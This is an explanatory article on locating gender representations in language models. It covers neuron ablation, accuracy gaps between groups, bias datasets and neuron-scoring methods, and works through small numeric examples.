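# Testing Where a Model Holds a Concept by Removing Neurons and Comparing Accuracy Between Groups

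## What the experiment tests and what a reader needs to know first

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text. After training, it can usually identify that a biography describes a woman, or that "sister" goes with "she", although nobody programmed it with rules about gender. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks work internally, want to know where in the network a concept such as gender is represented. A common method is to switch off a small set of neurons, the network's smallest computing units, and see which answers get worse.

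Researchers collect texts about men and texts about women, and score every neuron for how strongly it relates to gender. They measure the model's accuracy on each set of texts, switch off the few neurons with the highest scores, and measure again. If accuracy falls sharply on one set but not the other, they infer that those neurons held the concept. Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, drew this inference about GPT-2 large, an OpenAI model from 2019, after switching off at most eleven of its roughly 184,000 neurons at a time. Whether the inference is sound depends on what a neuron does and what "held" means.

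### How a neuron changes the next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one. This list is the running state, written x below and called the residual stream in the technical literature. It passes through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. An attention block brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token separately. Each block adds its output to the running state. Feed-forward blocks make up about two thirds of a transformer's parameters (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*).

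A neuron, here, is one unit in the hidden layer of a feed-forward block. It has two fixed vectors, k and v, which the model learns in training. For each token the block compares k with the running state, passes the result through a simple function f, and gets one number, the activation m. It then adds m times v to the running state. Leaving out constant terms, the whole block computes:

m = f(k · x), for each neuron

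new x = x + m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

So k determines when a neuron is active, and v determines what it adds. Newer models often calculate m in a more complicated way. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which m is the product of two terms, one of which works as a gate. Each neuron still adds its activation times one fixed vector to the output (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

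To choose the next word, the model gives each word in its vocabulary a score e · x, where e is the word's vector and x is the final running state. It exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum to get probabilities. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* that when a single neuron adds m times v to the state, it multiplies each word's exponentiated score by exp(m × (e · v)). If m is positive, words whose vectors point the same way as v gain probability relative to the others, and words whose vectors point the opposite way lose it. A negative m reverses the effect.

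Researchers can therefore multiply v by the word vectors and see which words score highest and lowest. Veloso and Schütze (2026) did this in *GKnow* for a neuron in layer 31 of the open model Olmo-7b. The top words included "Spokesman", "handsome" and "Brothers", and the bottom words were "she", "her", "herself", "She" and "woman". When this neuron's activation is positive, it lowers the scores of feminine words. This method shows only the neuron's direct effect. Unless the neuron is in the last block, later blocks also respond to the changed running state.

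A block with three neurons shows the arithmetic. Suppose the running state has two numbers and the vocabulary has two words, with e = (1, 0) for "she" and e = (0, 1) for "he". The first number in the final state is then the score for "she", and the second is the score for "he". The function f turns negative numbers into zero. A biography of a woman reaches the block as x = (1, 1), and a biography of a man as x = (0.5, 1.5).

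| Neuron | k | v | m, woman's biography | m, man's biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | (−2, 1) | (−1, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |

For the woman's biography, the block adds 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (2, 1), so the state becomes (3, 2) and "she" gets a probability of 73%. For the man's biography, the state becomes (1, 3.5) and "he" gets 92%. Both answers are right. Removing neuron 1 by setting its activation to zero changes the woman's final state to (1, 2), so "she" falls to 27% and the answer is wrong. The man's final state becomes (0, 3.5), so "he" rises to 97% and the answer stays right.

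In real blocks, far more neurons are active at once. In the 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues studied, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least about 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any single neuron in it. Because so many neurons contribute at once, many researchers concluded for years that single neurons were the wrong thing to study. They turned to sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that re-express activations as a larger set of features.

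Several results from 2026 have renewed interest in neurons as a unit of analysis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. One neuron from that paper, in a Llama model, adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention "John", so looking only at k would have missed what the neuron does.

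Even sparse computation can use many neurons, however. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token for their predictions to stay almost unchanged. Within a model family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. An experiment that removes ten neurons therefore depends on gender being much more concentrated than the model's computation in general.

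### Ablation, groups and the accuracy gap

Ablation means replacing a neuron's activation with a value that doesn't depend on the current input, to see what changes. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a reference set of inputs. Some researchers zero the vector v and leave the activation m unchanged, which has the same effect as zero ablation because the neuron's contribution is the product of m and v.

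The concept is the property the researchers are trying to locate in the model. In practice, they define it with a set of labelled examples, such as biographies labelled "male" or "female", so the experiment can only find what distinguishes the labelled groups. If the women in the set are mostly nurses and the men mostly surgeons, a neuron for nursing will look like a neuron for gender.

A group is the set of examples that share one value of the concept, such as all the biographies of women. Accuracy on a group is the share of its examples that the model answers correctly. The accuracy gap is the absolute difference between two groups:

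accuracy gap = |accuracy on group A − accuracy on group B|

A model that gets 95 of 100 biographies of men right and 80 of 100 biographies of women right has a gap of 15 percentage points. The gap is an absolute value, so it doesn't show which group has the higher accuracy and is hard to interpret without the two accuracies next to it. In the three-neuron example, ablating neuron 1 raises the gap from 0 to 100 points.

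### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Researchers who report finding the neurons for gender may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the next.

The weakest claim is that an observer can read the concept from the neurons. This is true if a probe, a small classifier trained on the neurons' activations, can identify the group. Neuron 3 in the example would pass this test, because its activation is 0 for the woman's biography and 0.5 for the man's. But ablating it changes neither answer. "She" stays at 73% for the woman's biography, and "he" falls from 92% to 82% for the man's. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) raises this objection to probes in general: a probe establishes a correlation, and the information may be present by coincidence without playing any part in the model's predictions.

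A stronger claim is that the model uses the neurons for the concept. This is a causal claim, so testing it requires an intervention such as ablation. Neuron 1 passes the test because removing it turns a right answer into a wrong one. The result is easy to misread, though, because removing neurons can also cause a wrong answer about gender by damaging the model generally or by biasing it towards one answer regardless of the text.

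The strongest claim is that the concept is stored in those neurons and nowhere else. This is false for neuron 1. With it removed, the two biographies end at different states, (1, 2) and (0, 3.5), so a probe could still tell them apart. They already differed before the block, when their running states were (1, 1) and (0.5, 1.5). Real transformers have the same structure, so any information about a person's gender from earlier layers stays in the running state when researchers remove a neuron, and later neurons can use it.

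Some direct evidence also suggests that a causal effect is a poor guide to storage. Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, discuss causal tracing, a method that uses interventions to locate facts in a model. Researchers successfully edited facts at locations the method identified, but later work found that its results did not predict where an edit would succeed. Shone and Dunlap also report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Facts about the world may behave differently from gender, but their result makes it less likely that a concept the model needs as often as gender is stored only in a handful of neurons.

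### Where the method comes from

The reasoning behind the experiment comes from lesion studies, in which neuroscientists look at which abilities a person or animal loses when part of the brain is damaged. If an ability is lost, they infer that the damaged part was needed for it. In the classic case, from 1861, the French surgeon Paul Broca examined the brain of a patient who had lost almost all speech and found damage in the left frontal lobe. The procedure is much cleaner in artificial networks because a researcher can remove exactly one unit, put it back, and run the same input again.

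Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, applied it to image classifiers. They clamped units to a fixed value and measured how much worse the network did. They also borrowed a measure of selectivity from neuroscience, which compares a unit's average activity for its favourite class with its average activity for all the others:

selectivity = (favourite − others) / (favourite + others)

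A unit that responds to only one class has a selectivity of 1, and a unit that responds equally to all classes has a selectivity of 0. The data did not support the assumption, held by many researchers, that highly selective units were the important ones. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and the damage from ablation was 0.095. In a network for small colour photographs it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less there. The study added a demonstration, on trained networks, that being able to read a class from a unit is no sign that the network depends on that unit.

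Morcos and colleagues had measured damage over all classes together. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured accuracy class by class and showed that the overall figure can hide large losses in single classes. Their best-known example is a unit that responds to beds, in a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 15 points on bedrooms and by 23 on youth hostels, or about 46 of the 200 hostel test images. Removing a unit for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. They also removed units in sequence, each time picking the one that hurt a given class most. Removing ten units this way lowered accuracy on the class by more than 40 points on average, while removing a random set made a negligible difference.

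Comparing accuracy between groups developed directly from this work, and the large drops in accuracy are too big to be noise. But selectivity remained a rough guide to the effect of removing a unit. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review, reports a correlation of about −0.22 between a unit's selectivity and its largest effect on any one class (negative because accuracy falls), and adds that many highly selective units were unimportant. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) notes that the class that loses accuracy is not always the one the unit responds to, and that gains in other classes can cancel the loss in overall accuracy.

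Vig and colleagues intervened on neurons to study gender in language models. They gave GPT-2 sentences such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. In their example, "he" had a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. To find out which neurons contributed to the difference, they left "nurse" in the text but gave chosen neurons the activations that "man" would have produced. Changing about 4% of the neurons in GPT-2 small was enough to match the effect of changing all of them.

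The study added a test of whether a model uses a social concept and a way to measure how much of an effect passes through a given set of neurons. The 4% does not carry over to the ablation experiment because the methods differ. Vig and colleagues swapped activations rather than removing them, and they measured a ratio of probabilities, where later experiments measure accuracy. Their "neuron" is also one coordinate of a layer's representation of a word, not a hidden unit of a feed-forward block. One of their findings matters for any experiment that picks neurons by individual score. In GPT-2 small, the effects of changing neurons one at a time summed to 4.0, while changing them all together gave an effect of 112.3. Most of the effect came from neurons acting jointly, which scoring each neuron alone will miss.

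## Choosing the concept, the groups and the task

Before choosing any neurons, researchers have to decide what they mean by gender, because a model can answer "she" for several unrelated reasons. Veloso and Schütze built GKnow, a collection of 91,490 short English prompts, to separate some of these reasons. They ran their experiments on a sample of 6,992 prompts.

### Four things called gender

Factual gender is part of a word's meaning. A sister is female by definition, so "The sister is nice, isn't" should continue with "she". Stereotypical gender is an assumption about who does a job or has a trait, and it can change with time and culture. The stereotypical continuation of "The nurse is nice, isn't" is also "she", but nothing in the sentence makes that correct. If researchers count "she" as the correct answer to both prompts, they measure knowledge of English and a prejudice as if they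 were one ability.

The gender of a name falls between the two. Veloso and Schütze class "Mary is nice, isn't" as a factual prompt, but they acknowledge that assuming a person's gender from a name can be wrong. Models may also treat names differently from explicit words. In *BBQ*, Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that two of the larger models they tested relied on gender stereotypes more often when choosing between names such as "Robert" than between labels such as "man".

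The fourth thing is the model's tendency to produce a gendered pronoun at all. "The nurse laughed because" can continue with "she" or "he", but also with "the" or "they". A neuron that makes any pronoun more likely will look like a gender neuron if researchers track only the probability of "she". Veloso and Schütze saw a similar effect in Olmo-7b. They counted the personal pronouns among the model's ten most likely next words across a set of prompts, and zeroing five neurons cut the total from 308 to 130, while plain verbs became more common. A prompt that ends in "isn't" reduces this problem because English grammar almost requires a pronoun there.

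The four kinds may share neurons. In GKnow, removing neurons chosen for their role in stereotypical predictions also damaged factual predictions. An experiment can detect this overlap only if its prompts keep the kinds separate.

### Concept tasks and outcome tasks

In a concept task, the right answer is the concept itself. Kavuri and colleagues gave GPT-2 large a biography and added up the probabilities it assigned to a set of masculine words as the next word. They did the same for a set of feminine words and took the gender with the larger total as the model's answer.

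If an ablation removes gender completely, the answer can no longer depend on whom the biography describes. Suppose the model then answers "woman" for a share p of the biographies in each group:

accuracy on women = p

accuracy on men = 1 − p

balanced accuracy = (p + 1 − p) / 2 = 50%

accuracy gap = |2p − 1|

Balanced accuracy is 50% for any value of p, but the gap can be anywhere from 0 to 100 points, depending on which answer the model defaults to.

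In an outcome task, the right answer is something other than gender, such as the person's occupation, and researchers score accuracy separately for women and men. They suspect that the model uses gender as a shortcut, for instance by guessing "nurse" rather than "surgeon" when the biography describes a woman. Removing the shortcut should narrow the accuracy gap between women and men while leaving the model otherwise accurate. Random guessing among 28 occupations would be right less than 4% of the time, so a balanced accuracy of 50% has no special meaning here.

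The same numbers can therefore support opposite conclusions. For example, a model might start with 80% accuracy on women and 90% on men, for a balanced accuracy of 85% and a gap of 10 points.

| Result after ablation | Concept task: name the gender | Outcome task: name the occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Women 85%, men 85% (gap 0, balanced accuracy 85%) | Failure: the model still tells the groups apart | Success: the gap has closed and accuracy has held |
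| Women 10%, men 90% (gap 80, balanced accuracy 50%) | What removal predicts: the model answers "man" nine times in ten, whatever the text | Failure: the model now does far worse on women |

The bottom-left result is what we would expect if the concept had been removed, but it doesn't prove removal, because a model that still separates the groups internally could also start answering "man" more often.

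### What the datasets contain

Four public datasets besides GKnow appear repeatedly in this work. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) contains online biographies. Parrish and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) contains sentences with competing completions. *DiFair* (Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar, 2023) contains sentences from Wikipedia and Reddit, each with one gendered word blanked out.

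| Dataset | Size | What the model does | What it measures about gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios | 397,340 biographies, 28 occupations | Names the occupation or the gender | Mostly pronouns and names, if they stay in the text |
| BBQ | 58,492 questions, nine categories of bias | Picks one of two people, or "unknown" | Stereotypical gender |
| StereoSet | Four domains, one of them gender | Ranks three completions | Stereotypical gender |
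| DiFair | 2,506 sentences | Fills in a blank | Factual gender in 984 sentences, a lean towards either gender in 1,522 |

De-Arteaga and colleagues collected biographies by searching a web archive for lines in which a name is followed by "is a" and a job title. They removed that first sentence and had classifiers predict the occupation from the rest. The biographies are 18 to 194 tokens long, with a median of 72. The number of biographies per occupation ranges from 1,406 for rappers to 118,400 for professors. The gender labels come from the pronouns in the text.

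It therefore matters a great deal whether the biographies keep their pronouns. If they do, a model can get the person's gender almost directly from the text, and an ablation may find neurons that use a recent "she" to predict the next one. De-Arteaga and colleagues also made a scrubbed version without first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs". Classifiers they trained to recover gender from the scrubbed biographies were right 65.5% and 68.2% of the time, on a test set with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. In the experiment by Kavuri and colleagues, GPT-2 large named the gender correctly for 98.4% of the men and 95.1% of the women before any ablation. The models and test sets differ, but accuracy that high suggests GPT-2 was using pronouns and names.

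For the outcome task, scrubbing gives a useful preview of what a successful ablation might achieve. With all words left in, the simplest classifier recognised 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female ones. Scrubbing reduced the gaps between women and men across occupations and left overall accuracy roughly unchanged. But large gaps remained in some occupations, partly because the classifiers used words such as "women" and "husband" as substitutes for the missing ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that one classifier gave weight to the word "women" in occupations with little or no gap. Such weights are weak evidence of what a model uses, but they are a reason not to treat a zero gap as proof that gender plays no part.

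Each BBQ item describes two people and has an ambiguous and a disambiguated version. In one item, a girl and a boy stay behind after a maths class, and the question is who is bad at maths. The ambiguous version gives no other information, so the right answer is "unknown". The disambiguated version adds that one of them found the class too easy and the other was afraid of failing, so the right answer is the one who was afraid. Each item also has a reversed question (here, who is good at maths), which helps detect a model that picks "girl" regardless of the question.

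The natural accuracy gap in BBQ is between questions whose answer fits the stereotype and questions whose answer contradicts it. It was more than five points on gender for most models that Parrish and colleagues tested. For wrong answers they added a bias score:

bias score = 2 × (stereotyped answers / answers other than "unknown") − 1

For ambiguous questions, the score is twice the share of stereotyped answers among all answers other than "unknown", minus 1, multiplied by the share of questions the model got wrong. If a model correctly answers "unknown" to 40 of 100 ambiguous questions and gives the stereotyped answer to 45 of the other 60, its score is (2 × 45/60 − 1) × 0.6 = 0.3, or 30%.

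A low bias score can mean that the model is too weak for the test. In *Fairness Pruning*, Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026) ran BBQ on the small model Llama-3.2-1B, which answered 10.0% of ambiguous questions and 52.3% of disambiguated ones correctly. A model that nearly always named one of the two people at random would score about the same. Yet Llama's bias score on ambiguous questions was only 1.7%. BBQ's stereotypes are also specific to the United States, and it has no separate section on professions, as *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) notes, so it cannot replace an occupation task.

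Each StereoSet item offers a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated completion. *Taking a Step Back*, van der Wal's (2026) thesis on measuring bias, gives an example in which girls tend to be more "soft", "determined" or "fish" than boys. The unrelated option checks that the model prefers meaningful completions to meaningless ones (Öztürk et al., 2023, *How Different Is Stereotypical Bias Across Languages?*). None of the options is a right answer, so StereoSet can't be used to compare accuracy between women and men.

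The usual score is the share of items on which the model prefers the stereotype, with 50% as the ideal. Zakizadeh and colleagues object that a model can reach 50% by being strongly stereotypical on half the items and strongly anti-stereotypical on the other half. Ablation could also move the score towards 50% by making the model's preferences arbitrary. The anti-stereotypical word doesn't always indicate the other gender ("determined" does not), so a shift towards it is not necessarily a shift from feminine to masculine.

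DiFair is the only one of the four that tests separately for factual gender. On its gender-specific sentences, where another word settles the answer, a model should strongly favour one gender. On its neutral sentences it should favour neither. For each sentence, Zakizadeh and colleagues take the probability of the likeliest masculine word and of the likeliest feminine word, and average the absolute difference over the set:

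gender-specific score = average of |p(masculine) − p(feminine)|

gender-neutral score = 1 − average of |p(masculine) − p(feminine)|

The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either one is low. A human annotator scored 93.85%.

Testing on both neutral and gender-specific sentences reveals a failure that a bias test alone would miss. Compressed versions of two standard models, BERT and RoBERTa, looked much fairer on the neutral sentences, but they had become worse at filling blanks in general. On the gender-specific sentences, BERT's top guess was a gendered word of any kind 80% of the time, compared with 58% for the compressed version. When a model gives every gendered word a low probability, the difference between the masculine and feminine probabilities is also small. An ablation can reduce measured bias in the same way.

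DiFair's formula uses an absolute difference, so a model that confidently picks the wrong gender scores as well as one that confidently picks the right one. An ablation that turned every "she" into "he" could therefore leave the gender-specific score unchanged. Because their models predict the next word, Veloso and Schütze kept only the DiFair sentences with the blank at the end, which left 49 gender-specific and 63 neutral ones. With 49 sentences, one changed answer changes accuracy by about two percentage points. The same filter left 104 of StereoSet's gender items.

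### Prompt pairs that differ in one word

Researchers isolate gender by writing pairs of prompts that are identical except for one word or phrase, because biographies of women and men differ in many other ways. Martra and colleagues use "A man approached the officer on the street. The officer assumed" and the same text with "woman" in place of "man". Any difference in a neuron's activation must come from that one change.

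The two prompts must also have the same number of tokens. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may keep one word whole and split another in two. Every later word is then one position later in one prompt than in the other, so a researcher comparing activations at position 7 might compare a neuron's response to "the" with its response to "street". Swapping activations between the prompts has the same problem. Veloso and Schütze replaced the subject of each prompt with one of the opposite gender, and when the lengths did not match, they looked for another gendered noun that made them match.

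This requirement limits which words researchers can test. Martra and colleagues checked their 70 English pairs, which cover five demographic categories, against the tokenizer of Llama-3.2-1B. When they moved to Salamandra-2B, which has a different tokenizer, they had to skip pairs that no longer matched, so the two models were not tested on the same set. In Spanish, changing a doctor's gender changes both the article and the noun ("el médico", "la médica"). A neuron that responds to such a pair may be tracking grammatical agreement.

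Minimal pairs also test only the effect of explicit gender words. When De-Arteaga and colleagues swapped the gendered words in their biographies and removed first names, the predicted occupation changed for between 4.6% and 12.2% of biographies, depending on the classifier. They point out that this shows what a classifier would predict if the same biography used the other pronouns, but not what it would predict if the person were of the other gender, because much else in the biography might then differ too. Neurons chosen from minimal pairs are therefore, at most, neurons for explicit gender words.

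### Do the labels measure the intended concept?

In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures the property it is meant to measure. Van der Wal applies several of psychologists' validity checks to bias in language models, and the same checks suit ablation experiments equally well.

Researchers can check whether different measures of the same property agree. Measures of bias in language models often disagree, and several comparisons have found no positive relation between measures that should capture the same thing. Neurons found with one dataset may therefore have no effect on another, even if the descriptions of both datasets mention gender.

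A second check is whether the test covers the whole concept. Van der Wal separates gender stereotypes from the tendency to treat male as the default. In GKnow's results before ablation, Olmo-7b gave the expected pronoun a probability of 36% when it was "he" but only 9% when it was "she" on prompts with stereotyped subjects. With names as subjects, the figures were 74% and 80%. The model had no general difficulty with "she", so the first result looks like a default to "he" on top of any stereotype. An ablation could weaken that default without changing the stereotypes, and a researcher would find this hard to detect from the accuracy gap alone.

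De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that their binary gender labels erase people who are neither men nor women. A test that compares only "she" with "he" can also mismeasure an ablation's effect. If the ablation moves probability from "she" to "they", the test may miss the change or record it as a shift towards men.

The meaning of the labels can also change between choosing the neurons and testing the model. Kavuri and colleagues sorted occupations by hand into stereotypically male and stereotypically female, and used 2,000 biographies of each kind to choose their neurons. They then tested whether the model could name the person's gender. A male nurse would count as a female example when the neurons are chosen, but as a man when the model is tested. Their neurons clearly affect gendered words, but the design cannot show whether they represent gender, a stereotype about jobs, or both.

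Even when the labels are sound, the groups may differ in topic before any neuron is removed. Suppose a model names the occupation correctly for 90% of nurses and 60% of surgeons, whether they are women or men. If 80% of the women are nurses and 80% of the men are surgeons, accuracy is 84% on women and 66% on men, an 18-point gap even though the model ignores gender. If removing a neuron for surgical vocabulary then lowers accuracy on surgeons to 40%, accuracy falls to 80% on women and 50% on men. The gap grows to 30 points, which makes the neuron look as if it held information about men.

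Length and difficulty can mislead in the same way, since a longer biography usually contains more clues. The simplest safeguard is to compare women and men within each occupation. De-Arteaga and colleagues similarly trained their gender classifiers on 1,000 women and 1,000 men from each of the 21 occupations, out of 28, that had enough of both. Balancing the groups therefore tends to exclude the occupations with the most uneven gender split, where using gender as a shortcut would help a model most.

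## Choosing which neurons to remove

After choosing the groups and the task, researchers score every neuron for gender and remove the highest-scoring ones. Some researchers compare a neuron's activation on texts about women with its activation on texts about men. Others estimate how much the neuron changes the model's output. These methods often give different neurons, and the choice of method affects which layers appear to contain gender.

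### Comparing activations between groups

The obvious score is the difference between a neuron's average activation on the two groups. But activations differ in size from neuron to neuron, and a difference of 0.5 means little if the activation swings by 10 from one token to the next. Cohen's d, a standard measure in statistics, divides the difference by the typical spread:

d = (mean for women − mean for men) / √((variance for women + variance for men) / 2)

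A d of 0.5 means that the two averages are half a standard deviation apart.

You, Nikeghbal and Diesner (2026), in *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*, used Cohen's d to look for feminine, masculine and gender-neutral neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They compared each category with the other two combined. They also measured how often a neuron is active, meaning that its activation is above zero. If a neuron is active on a share p of the tokens in feminine sentences and a share q of the tokens in all other sentences, then:

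log-odds difference = log(p / (1 − p)) − log(q / (1 − q))

A neuron that is active on 20% of tokens in feminine sentences and 11% elsewhere has a log-odds difference of 0.70, which means its odds of being active are about twice as high in feminine sentences. A third measure is the difference in means divided by the mean for the other categories. You and colleagues combined all three measures and assigned each neuron to the category where its combined score was highest. The neuron also had to have a d of at least 0.5 and a log-odds difference of at least 0.7, and to be active on at least 8% of tokens.

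This rule can mislabel neurons that work through negative activations. A neuron with "he" at the top of its word list and "she" at the bottom raises "she" whenever its activation is negative. If its activation is negative mostly in feminine sentences, the neuron has a negative d for the feminine category, so the rule does not label it as feminine.

Martra and colleagues use a simpler score, computed from their pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute:

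BiasScore = average over pairs of |mean activation on prompt 1 − mean activation on prompt 2|

Each mean covers all the tokens in a prompt. BiasScore uses absolute values, so a neuron that is higher for "woman" in half the pairs and lower in the other half can score as high as one that is consistently higher. It also doesn't divide by the spread. Martra and colleagues propose a combined score that protects neurons with large weights, but they used only BiasScore to select neurons for their ablations.

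This example uses three invented neurons to show how much the choice of score matters. The last column gives each neuron's direct effect on the score difference between "she" and "he". It is the difference in activation multiplied by how strongly the neuron's output vector v favours "she" over "he".

| Neuron | Mean, women | Mean, men | Standard deviation | Raw difference | Cohen's d | v's push towards "she" | Direct effect |
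|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| B | 5.50 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| C | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.60 |

Neuron A ranks first by Cohen's d, B by the raw difference, and C by the direct effect. Neither activation score uses v, so neither measures whether a neuron that responds to gender also affects the answer.

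Ranking neurons by how much a gender probe relies on them has the same weakness. Antverg and Belinkov (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, criticised the common practice of judging such a ranking with the same probe that produced it, because a good result may reflect a good probe rather than a good ranking. They also showed that the information a probe can read from neurons differs from the information the model uses, so a ranking that works very well for the probe may be a poor guide to what an ablation will change.

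### Measuring the effect on the output

Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, starts from the gradient: how fast an output changes when an activation changes slightly. The gradient at a neuron's actual activation can be misleading. If the model is already certain of its answer, a small change has almost no effect, even if removing the neuron altogether would change the answer. The method therefore moves the activation from zero up to its actual value m and averages the gradient along the way:

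score = m × (average gradient of the output as the activation goes from 0 to m)

*The Devil Is in the Neurons* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adapted this method to bias by replacing the output with the gap between the probabilities of two groups, |P(female) − P(male)|. It used 20 steps between zero and m. It tested BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in blanks, on prompts of the form "The gender of this lonely person is", followed by a blank. Nothing in such a prompt indicates a gender, so the method finds neurons behind the model's assumptions about people rather than neurons that recognise a woman in a text.

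For a single neuron, the exact version of this score is the gap with the neuron intact minus the gap with its activation set to zero, so the score estimates the effect of zero ablation. But because the gap is an absolute value, the score can miss a neuron's effect. In the three-neuron example from the start, the woman's biography gives "she" 73% and "he" 27%, a gap of 46 points. Without neuron 1, the figures are 27% and 73%. The gap is still 46 points, so neuron 1 gets a score of zero even though removing it reverses the answer. That may be acceptable for Liu and colleagues, who wanted to shrink the gap, but it makes the score unsuitable for finding every neuron that affects gender.

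Scoring the gap made the selection more specific. For comparison, Liu and colleagues applied ordinary integrated gradients to each group's probability separately and removed all the neurons that either search found. In RoBERTa, this reduced the share of StereoSet items on which the model preferred a meaningful completion to an unrelated one from 91.7% to 30.6%. Removing the neurons selected by the gap instead left that share at 91.4% and reduced the preference for stereotypes from 62.5% to 57.4%. Scoring the gap leaves out neurons that affect "female" and "male" equally, which tend to be useful for many other things.

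Causal mediation analysis scores a component by the activation swap that Vig and colleagues used, between prompts such as "The nurse said that" and "The man said that". Chintam and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, the parallel units that make up its attention blocks, but the formula works equally well for neurons. It uses the ratio of the anti-stereotypical pronoun's probability to the stereotypical one's:

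effect = average over sentences of (ratio after the swap / ratio before the swap − 1)

If swapping one component raises the ratio of "he" to "she" from 0.14 to 0.21, its effect is 0.5. Unlike the activation scores, this measure includes everything later layers do with the change.

A greedy search picks the best component, keeps it swapped, and tests all the others again, to catch components that matter only in combination. Choosing ten attention heads in GPT-2 small this way takes 1,395 tests, but choosing ten neurons in GPT-2 large would take about 1.8 million, each run on the whole dataset.

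Learning a mask takes less compute. Chintam and colleagues gave every head a number between 0 and 1 that set how much of its output to replace with its output from the other sentence. They then trained these numbers to change the pronoun predictions as much as possible while using few heads and changing the model's other predictions as little as possible. The last condition favors heads that affect pronoun predictions specifically. Of the ten heads the mask selected, five were also in both the set found by causal mediation and the set found by a third method, which tests the connections between components, while four were in neither.

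### The NEAT rule step by step

The methods so far need many runs of the model. Testing each of GPT-2 large's 184,320 neurons on 2,000 biographies would take about 369 million runs. Kavuri and colleagues avoid most of this by compressing the biographies into a single input. Their rule has five steps:

1. Run the model on 2,000 biographies of people in stereotypically female occupations. Average the last layer's running states over all tokens in each biography, and then over all biographies. The result is a list of 1,280 numbers, the female concept vector.
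2. Feed this vector into the bottom of the model in place of a word's embedding, the list of numbers that normally represents a token there.
3. In each layer, compute the running state after the feed-forward block, once with all neurons and once with a single neuron's contribution set to zero.
4. Convert both states directly into word probabilities with the model's final normalisation, which rescales the state, and its output layer. Skip all the layers in between.
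5. Compare the change in log-probability for a list of feminine words ("she", "mother", "queen") and a list of masculine words ("he", "father", "king"), and rank the neurons by the difference.

For female neurons the score is:

female score = sum over feminine words of |change in log p| − sum over masculine words of |change in log p|

The male score starts from a male concept vector and swaps the two word lists.

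We can illustrate the calculation with the three-neuron block. If the female concept vector enters the block as x = (1, 1), the final state is (3, 2) and the scores are 3 for "she" and 2 for "he". We leave out the normalisation and represent the rest of the vocabulary with other words whose exponentiated scores sum to 148.

| Neuron removed | Final state | Change in log p("she") | Change in log p("he") | Female score |
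|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | −1.90 | +0.10 | 1.79 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | +0.03 | −0.97 | −0.95 |
| 3 | (3, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron 1 ranks first, as expected. But because the method uses absolute values, a neuron that lowered the score for "she" by 2 would also get a positive female score of 0.90. A "female neuron" in this method is one whose removal changes the scores of feminine words more than those of masculine words, whether it raises or lowers them.

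One drawback of these shortcuts is that no real text produces an input like the concept vector, which is an average over thousands of biographies rather than a word. Feeding a last-layer state back in is still less arbitrary than it sounds, because GPT-2 uses the same word vectors at its input and output. Another drawback is that the model receives the vector as a single token, so attention has no other words to draw on. In a real biography, much of the information about gender reaches the last position from earlier words.

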